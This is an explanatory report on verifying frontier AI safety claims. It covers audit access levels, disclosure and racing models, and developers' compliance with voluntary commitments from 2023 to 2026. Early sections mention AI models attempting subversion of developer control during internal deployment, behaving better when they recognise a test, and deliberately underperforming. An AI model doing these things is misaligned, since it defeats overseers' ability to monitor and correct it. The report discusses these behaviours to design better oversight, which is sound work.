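# Why AI developers and governments accept or refuse independent verification of safety claims

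## What independent verification is and what accepting it involves

Independent verification of AI safety claims means that an outside party checks what a developer or government says about the risks of an AI system. A safety claim is a statement that a system, or the way people build and run it, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Most such claims come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments make similar claims about the AI they run or permit. Most of the evidence is on the claimant's servers and in its files, so an outsider can check little unless the claimant agrees. Developers have agreed to some checks and resisted others.

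### One claim, and what would confirm it

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, has listed four claims that a developer must be able to make to keep building frontier models safely. One, in its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), is that the model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, often long before any customer sees it. Subversion is an attempt by the model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under the developer's control, for example by tampering with the training of the next model.

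Testing the finished model cannot confirm this, because a test shows how a model behaves in situations the tester sets up, while the claim concerns what the model did over months of real work. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator would therefore want the logs of what the model did, including its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). She would also want to know how the monitoring works and what happened to each alert, and to talk to the people who handled the alerts, because an episode that somebody attributed to a harmless bug may not appear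 in any incident file.

Sampling the logs can show that attempts are rare, but not that there were none. If the evaluator reads 3,000 logs chosen at random and finds no attempt, a standard statistical rule lets her conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one log in a thousand contains one. If the model ran a million tasks inside the company, there could still have been up to a thousand attempts. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every attempt she reads. To show that the model never made an attempt, she needs automated monitoring of the whole record and some reason to trust the monitor, such as a trial in which people plant fake attempts and count how many it catches.

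The verifier also needs to confirm that the record includes every relevant system, training run and decision, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the completeness problem. She cannot do this from the logs alone, because a set of logs cannot prove that no other set exists.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, while verification checks whether a specific claim is true. The two overlap, but neither includes the other. A tester who reports how many hacking exercises a model solved has evaluated the model. She has also verified something only if the developer made a claim that her result bears on, such as that the model falls below a certain level of hacking skill.

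Verifiers can also review a developer's argument without running any new tests. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the argument together with non-public material, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, citing significant problems of analytical rigour. This finding leaves open whether the risk is in fact low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but recommended a bigger sample and finer response options in the company's surveys of internal model use.

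An audit is broader than either, because it is a structured check of both claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The standard matters because a developer can make claims that are easy to confirm. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could quickly confirm that without learning anything about the system's safety.

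"Third-party assessment" covers all of this and more. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, divides such assessments into three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole chain of reasoning. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods. Supplementation means bringing in outside specialists or extra staff, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating claims. A company can therefore report third-party work on a model when no outsider has verified anything. Even in confirmation, a reviewer who reads only documents learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

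### What makes a checker independent

Ownership is the simplest test of independence. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding equity in the company under audit, and they do not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it is well separated from the product teams. They also want audit firms not to rely on one client for much of their revenue. Other industries commonly limit a client's share to 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

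Financial independence is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues in effect treat this condition as necessary but insufficient, since an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Refusing money does not remove the problem. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but developers have given it model access and tokens (units of model use). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that such arrangements "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The same article notes that the consulting firm Accenture, which is to evaluate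 Anthropic from the inside, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. Personal ties are common too, because the people competent to do the work have mostly met through their careers.

A checker also needs to choose her own methods. If the developer picks the tests, it can pick ones its model passes, and if it sees the questions in advance, it can train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the metrics and the criteria for success, and to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected.

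Accepting verification also raises the question of who controls publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, from unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside them could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Developers have good reason to want some control, since a report can reveal trade secrets or ways to defeat safeguards. But if evaluators can publish only favorable findings, the public learns no more from them than from the developer's own statements.

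### Forms of access

The shallowest access is through the public interface that customers use. An outsider can test it without permission, but only after release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and that query limits may leave too few results for statistical confidence.

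At the next level of access, the evaluator queries a version of the model without safeguards, ideally before release. Developers can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or supply a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse. This gives a better idea of the worst the model could do if someone defeated its protections. Reading the chain of thought helps the evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines it or deliberately underperforms. All this is still black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

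The next level of access is to the model's internals. Grey-box access exposes some of them, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access exposes all of them, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes), and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. Checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training, let the evaluator trace when a behaviour appeared. The risk to the developer rises at each step. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out a model's size and design from output probabilities alone, but they think restricted interfaces and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks.

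The remaining evidence comes from internal documents and staff: records of decisions, incident reports, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and interviews. For the claim about subversion, this evidence matters more than the model's internals, because an evaluator would learn from it which systems existed and who was monitoring them.

Evaluators with deep access also need enough time to use it. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five days to test the company's model Astra and got four. An evaluator may also test a version other than the final one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could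 not verify that the final configuration of its safeguards was effective. OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the public had to rely on the company's word.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same verdict can deserve very different amounts of trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors could state how much trust their verdicts deserve. The levels differ in what the auditor sees and, more importantly, in what the auditor has to accept without checking.

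| Level | What auditors examine | What they can detect | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks to a few months, through an interface with adjustable safeguards; some internal papers and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy or paperwork | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months, with partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
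| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over years, with full model access, continuous monitoring and computing records | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown way to break the cryptography |

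At AAL-1 an auditor could report that she found no sign of subversive tendencies in three weeks of testing, which is a different claim from the one about internal use. At AAL-2 she could say that the logs she sampled were clean and that staff followed the procedures she examined. She would need AAL-3 to say "never", or something close to it, and a reader who thinks the company would falsify its records would insist on AAL-4. The authors compare AAL-2 to the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

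In January 2026 the authors placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. The authors admit that these estimates are loose, and several of them work for organisations that would sell or perform such audits. Even so, a few million dollars a year is small beside a frontier developer's budget. If the figures are roughly right, the fee is unlikely to deter developers, and concerns about secrecy, delay and loss of control are more likely reasons.

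### Degrees of acceptance

A developer that "accepts" verification may have done any of four things. The least demanding is to promise a check, since a promise alone exposes no secrets. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Granting access takes more staff time and carries a greater risk of leaks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Allowing publication is a further concession, because the developer no longer decides what the public hears. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a developer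 has removed something important.

The last degree of acceptance is letting findings affect decisions. OpenAI changed how it estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models after outside reviewers criticised the method. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers who found faults that developers then fixed before release. Delaying or cancelling a release because of an outsider's finding would go much further. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations from inside a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

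A company need not take these steps in order. It can give an evaluator access to its files but forbid her to publish, or it can act on a finding without making it public.

### The parties

Developers are usually the ones being examined, and for now they also choose most of their examiners. Non-profit evaluators include METR and SecureBio. Commercial ones include Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to internal systems. In November 2026, OpenAI signed its own agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. NPR quotes an estimate that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations.

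Governments have three roles in verification. They check safety claims through institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on shared methods for such testing, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, made up of the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya and Singapore. Governments also make the rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. A government can also be examined itself, when it develops AI or when another state wants proof that it has kept an agreement.

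No single kind of evidence explains why a developer or government accepts a check. Published reviews are a skewed sample, because each exists only because a developer agreed to it, usually under a contract that outsiders cannot read, while a refusal may leave no trace. Companies and evaluators describe their own motives, but they have something to gain from what they say. Theorists can work out who ought to benefit from being checked, but not how much a given firm fears a leak. Experiments can isolate the effect of who pays an auditor, but most have been done in trades far from AI. The history of other industries shows what led firms to accept checks after they, too, had objected on grounds of secrecy or cost. Technical trials show whether a check can be done without exposing secrets, which helps to distinguish a developer with a real difficulty from one with an excuse. When one state checks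 another, neither can rely on a regulator to compel the other, and the closest precedent is arms control.

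## What theory predicts about who accepts checking

Economists have studied when sellers who know more about a product than buyers do will reveal what they know. Their best-known result implies that a developer with a safe system should want outsiders to check its claims, and that nearly every other developer would then have to accept checks too. The result depends on assumptions that fit goods such as apples and diamonds better than AI systems.

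### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but he may not lie. If he leaves a box unlabelled, buyers can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with any apples would have gained by saying so. If he writes "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number his words allow, so he does best to state the true one.

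Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

The same reasoning applies to developers deciding whether to let an outsider check them. If none accepts a check, the public assumes that each is of average safety. This underrates the safest developer, which can correct the mistake by accepting a check. The public then lowers its estimate of the rest, because their average is lower without the safest developer. The new estimate underrates the second-safest developer, so it accepts a check too. This continues until only the least safe developer refuses, and the public can infer from its refusal what a check would have found. Economists call this process unraveling. It can happen without a law requiring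 checks, and even if no developer cares about safety.

### A worked example

Five developers have safety levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A developer that accepts a check earns its true level minus the cost of the check. The public cannot tell the silent developers apart, so each of them earns the average level of the silent group. At a cost of 5, the group comes apart from the top:

| Developer's level | Silent group, including this developer | Silence earns | A check earns | Choice |
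|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 95 | Accept |
| 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 75 | Accept |
| 60 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 55 | Accept |
| 40 | 20, 40 | 30 | 35 | Accept |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | Stay silent |

All the developers except the worst accept a check, but only the two best earn more than they would have if nobody had accepted one. In that case all five would have earned 60, whereas the developers at 60, 40 and 20 now earn 55, 35 and 20. An industry could therefore oppose a general practice of checking even though its safest members would each accept a check on their own.

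If a check costs 55, no developer accepts it. The best developer would earn 100 − 55 = 45 by accepting and 60 by staying silent. It would refuse even if the public expected it to accept and so valued a silent developer at 50, the average of the other four.

When a check costs 45, the outcome depends on what the public expects. If the public expects no developer to accept a check, a silent developer earns 60, and the best developer stays silent because accepting would earn it only 100 − 45 = 55. If the public expects the best developer to accept, it assumes any silent developer is one of the other four. A silent developer then earns 50, so the best developer accepts and earns 55. The next-best developer would earn only 80 − 45 = 35 by accepting, so it stays silent in both cases. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that no developer gains by changing its choice alone. With these five levels,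 the same is true at any cost between 40 and 50. In that range, a change in what the public expects could lead the best developer to accept a check, even if the cost and every developer's safety stayed the same.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Grossman limits the argument to facts that a third party can confirm cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. A model's score on a fixed test resembles the diamond's weight, while "our model is safe" is closer to the boast. An outsider could confirm a claim such as "the model never attempted subversion" only with deep access to company records. A developer may therefore stay silent because it has no way to prove a true claim that it believes.

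Grossman proposes a warranty for products whose quality nobody can verify. The seller promises to pay if the product breaks down, and buyers suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. A warranty could work for ordinary failures of an AI product, but no developer could credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

The argument also requires that the seller knows the quality of his product and that buyers know he knows. AI developers only partly know the quality of their systems. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits partly because developers have limited ability to understand and anticipate the external risks of their systems. If the public cannot tell a developer that hides a bad result from one that has no result, silence is weaker evidence of danger.

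Milgrom's buyer can also detect when the salesman withholds information. In a variant of the model, the buyer has time for only some of the salesman's results, and the salesman reports the best ones. The buyer learns less but isn't fooled, because he assumes that the unreported results are no better than the worst one he saw. Someone reading a developer's safety report is in a similar position if the developer chose which tests to include. She may be worse off, because Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist and she may not.

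Finally, the audience has to penalise silence. Suppose instead that the public credits every silent developer with 60, whatever the others do. At a cost of 5, the developers at 100 and 80 still accept, since they earn 95 and 75. The developer at 60 would earn only 55 from a check, so it stays silent, as do the two below it, and all three get 60. At a cost of 45, even the best developer always refuses, because a check would earn it only 55, and the more hopeful of the two stable outcomes disappears. If half the audience is sceptical and half is indifferent, three developers accept at a cost of 5. The one at 60 accepts because silence would earn it only 50, halfway between 60 and the silent group's average of 40. The one at 40 stays silent because it gets 45 that way and would get 35 from a check. Similarly, *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds in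 a formal model that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a possible harm when a larger share of consumers is unaware of it.

Customers probably care little about evidence on the gravest risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), business customers pay more for a safer model because an unsafe one costs them money, but that analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. A firm that pays for fewer errors in its own work has little reason to pay extra for evidence about a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If this is right, customers will reward checks of reliability much more than checks of catastrophic risk, and any penalty for silence about catastrophic risk would have to come from governments, investors or the developers' own staff.

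### What a check costs the developer

The economists Hotz and Xiao, summarising the argument, note that unraveling works when verification costs almost nothing. An auditor's fee is small for a frontier developer, but *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also lists security risks and reputational damage. It argues that companies can reduce these burdens by borrowing practices from other industries. The example above combines all the burdens into one number, but different ones fall on different developers.

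The developer with the most valuable secrets has the most to lose if verification leaks them. If that developer is also the safest, it may refuse verification while less safe rivals accept. Its refusal would raise the average safety of the group that refuses, so the least safe developers in that group would look safer than they are.

Delay hurts a developer most when its competitors are close. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), falling behind competitors is probably the most salient threat to survival for many AI firms, because large liabilities are rare and uncertain. Spending commitments add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. A company with such obligations loses money during a delay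 even if the check finds nothing wrong.

Legal exposure depends on the result, because a bad finding, unlike a clean one, may become evidence in a lawsuit or give a regulator grounds to act. Suppose any developer below 50 loses an extra 20 from a bad finding, and the basic cost is still 5. The developer at 40 would then earn 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 from a check, against 30 from silence, and unraveling would stop at 60. Leaks and delay can deter any developer, but legal exposure deters the ones the public would most want checked. Legislators can reduce it with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it submits to a check.

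*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes legal exposure in a formal model of an AI vendor and its customer. The vendor chooses how auditable to make its product and how much to spend on reducing risk. The customer then decides whether to adopt the product and how closely to monitor it. If harm follows, the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, and the chance of evidence depends on the product's auditability and the customer's monitoring. Making a product more auditable therefore makes evidence against the vendor more likely, so the vendor needs an offsetting reason to do it, such as a buyer that insists on a minimum level of auditability. The model also allows for independent audits that produce evidence regardless of how auditable the vendor makes its product.

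### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Some developers do not know how safe their own systems are. Suppose a developer thinks its safety level is equally likely to be 20 or 100. The public is just as uncertain and values it at 60. If the developer must publish whatever a check finds, it will earn either 20 or 100, which averages 60, so it gains nothing on average and loses the 5 that the check costs. If a bad finding also brings a legal penalty of 20, its expected return falls to 60 − 5 − 10 = 45. In both cases, the developer does better on average by not checking.

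The calculation changes if the developer can hide a bad result. If the public doesn't know that a check took place, staying silent still earns the developer 60, so it can expect (100 + 60)/2 − 5 = 75 from a check. A developer may therefore want control over publication not only to protect secrets, but also because that control can make a check worthwhile. Developers may order more checks if they can withhold results than if they must publish them all, but the public may then see only the flattering ones. Requiring the check itself would avoid this problem, but would impose the cost on everyone.

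Once a finding is in writing, a company's managers also have to delay the release, pay for a repair or explain why they went ahead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a study of AI models, summarises research showing that people avoid information that would make a preferred action harder to justify, and that ignorance can protect their self-image. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from investigating or publicising results that could hurt sales or affect how regulators treat them.

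It is unknown how often developers deliberately avoid looking for faults in their systems, and outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate omission from a lack of time. Developers also have a good reason to look, since they cannot fix a fault they haven't found. They are most tempted to remain ignorant when somebody else would bear most of the harm.

### Choosing the checker

A developer that accepts a check usually also chooses who performs it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study this choice for anyone who needs an endorsement, such as the sponsor of a technical standard. The sponsor picks a certifier, which studies the proposal, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A certifier less sympathetic to the sponsor is less likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the sponsor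 charge more.

A developer may do better with a strict evaluator when customers want to be very sure that a model is safe. In a hypothetical market, half of all models are safe, and a developer does not know whether its own is. A friendly evaluator approves every safe model and 60% of the unsafe ones, while a strict evaluator approves every safe model and 10% of the unsafe ones. The friendly evaluator therefore approves 80% of all models, and 62.5% of those it approves are safe. The strict evaluator approves 55%, and about 91% of those are safe. If customers want to be 60% sure that a model is safe, either evaluator's approval is enough, so the developer picks the friendly one because approval is more likely. If they want to be 90% sure, only the strict evaluator's approval is enough.

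A developer with a good reputation may have less need of a strict evaluator. If customers are already 90% confident in a developer, approval from a friendly evaluator raises their confidence to about 94%, which satisfies even the demanding ones. Lerner and Tirole predict that sponsors of more attractive proposals choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found this pattern among real standard-setting organisations, where better standards tended to go to bodies that were friendlier to sponsors. Choosing a lenient evaluator therefore doesn't prove that a developer has something to hide. Strict evaluators are most useful to developers that expect to pass but that customers doubt.

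All of this requires users to know how strict each evaluator is. In AI, outsiders usually cannot read the contracts and have few past verdicts to compare. If they cannot tell a strict evaluator from a friendly one, a strict approval is worth no more to a developer than a lenient one, and no developer has a commercial reason to seek it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated what happens when evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they test. Only two matched pairs of runs used language models as participants, and their results did not fit the hypothesis from the simpler rule-based version, so this is weak evidence either way.

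### The race between developers

How much a developer loses by delaying a model depends on whether its rivals delay too. In the table below, two developers each decide whether to accept a check that delays their next model. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff.

| | Second developer accepts | Second developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer accepts** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
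| **First developer refuses** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

If its rival accepts, a developer gets 8 by accepting and 6 by refusing. If its rival refuses, the developer gets 1 by accepting and 4 by refusing. Each does best by matching the other, so joint acceptance and joint refusal are both stable. With these payoffs, a developer should accept the delay if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to accept. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or assurance game.

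If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 6, each developer would refuse verification no matter what its rival did, even though both would still prefer that both accept than that both refuse. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used that name in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories' view that no company can risk slowing down alone fits either game. The games differ in whether a developer would keep racing if it knew that its rivals had stopped. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between rival economies by assuming that each cares only about its capability relative to the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who see a trust dilemma between states,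 because a race raises the risk of a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, which would hurt the winner too.

Mutual checking can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A developer that secretly refuses earns 10 only until its rival finds out and starts racing again. If checks expose it halfway through, it averages (10 + 4)/2 = 7, less than the 8 it would earn if both accepted. Joint refusal is still stable, however, so each developer needs some reason to expect the other to accept. A rule that penalizes any developer that refuses can remove that need. With a penalty of 4, a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would earn 6 by refusing if its rival accepts and 0 if its rival refuses. It would earn 8 and 1 in the same two cases by accepting, so accepting is better whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all refusals, the penalty has to be 8 to have the same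 effect.

Recent models add the risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two developers that are either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, while two safe developers earn 59 each. Joint unsafe development is the only stable outcome if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, and joint safe development is the only one if it is above about 92.1%. Between those values, both outcomes are stable.

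In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β. If the effective hazard, a summary measure of the disaster risk from racing, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are stable.

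In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm has a small lead over a rival that never slows. For each unit of its initial profit, the firm earns 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows first, so it races, even though two evenly matched firms at this hazard would both earn more if they both held back.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys a model. A firm that breaks an understanding of mutual restraint can build up a hidden lead equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − g). In a middle range of risk, restraint is stable only if the lag is short enough, and they suggest that embedded evaluators who track internal research could shorten it. This gives a developer a reason to accept checks that is absent from the disclosure models, because checks reassure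 its rival and the developer gains from the rival's restraint. The reason applies only in that middle range, since no amount of transparency sustains restraint when the risk is low, and restraint can hold without transparency when the risk is high enough. Joint racing also remains stable at every lag, so evaluators could make restraint possible but not guarantee it.

For this purpose, evaluators would have to report on capability and speed, which an audit of safeguards may not cover. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies voluntarily signed in September 2026, because it provides for audits of safety controls but leaves each company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, three companies that race without limits face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If audits led each company to raise the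 share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4.1%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow only partly, and the risk would fall about 27% as much as it would under a common limit.

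Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. The 75% starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also leaves out how well the audits work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the burden of monitoring between states limits how long an agreement to pause can last.

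### The size of the costs

Grossman and Milgrom assume in their main results that verification costs nothing, and the racing models mostly concern the value of speed. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce an assumed pace of research. Nobody in this literature has measured what a frontier developer loses when it gives an outsider access. Only the companies could estimate the value of a leaked training method or a lost month, and even they may not know it.

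A refusal is hard to interpret without knowing what the check would cost the developer. At a cost of 5 in the example, only the least safe developer refuses. At 55, even the safest refuses, so outsiders can't infer anything about its safety from its refusal. A developer that wants to avoid a check therefore has an incentive to claim that its costs are near 55. The models also treat a developer as a single decision-maker, although its safety staff, lawyers and investors may each value the same check differently.

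Outsiders could learn something about why developers refuse checks by watching how they respond when circumstances change. For example, if developers accept checks soon after a law limits their liability, legal risk was probably a major reason they had refused.

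## What developers promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models. Developers have since made several similar promises to governments and in their own published policies. All were voluntary when the companies made them, so they show what developers will agree to when no law compels them and, to some extent, what they then do.

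### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The first is to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how people could misuse it or how it could go wrong. For every major public release the document covered, the companies would develop a testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts". The testing would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.

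Most of the companies already tested their systems with their own staff. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that the new step was an agreement by all of them to let outside experts test their systems before release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

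The duty also applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, such as GPT-4, so a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had no obligation. In September 2023, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the duty to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Each company still chose its experts and decided how long they had and what they could see. It had to publish the results of its adversarial testing in its own report, but the experts gained no right to publish. Arguably, a company could have complied by paying a few specialists to attack a model for a week.

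### How the companies scored

The most thorough check of compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

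OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no score because it had not signed.

Eight of the 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, earned the point for external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon did not. To earn it, a company had to describe an organised exercise by outsiders, separate from its internal testing and from any bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws). The standard was low enough that Stability AI, which makes image generators, met it by taking part in an event called the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

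Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. Only they earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly.

These scores measure only what companies disclosed. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, so a company with a zero may have acted without saying so. Apple also signed a year after the first group and had only about five months to disclose anything. Other scores may be too high. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company that exaggerated its testing would still have earned the point. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places: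 the average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little.

It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. White House officials acknowledged in 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the earlier signatories' business practices better. If so, a high score may mostly show which companies promised to do what they were already doing.

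### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed that their risk assessments should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as evaluations by independent third parties. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" took part in assessing their risks and their compliance, which a company could do by explaining that no outsider took part.

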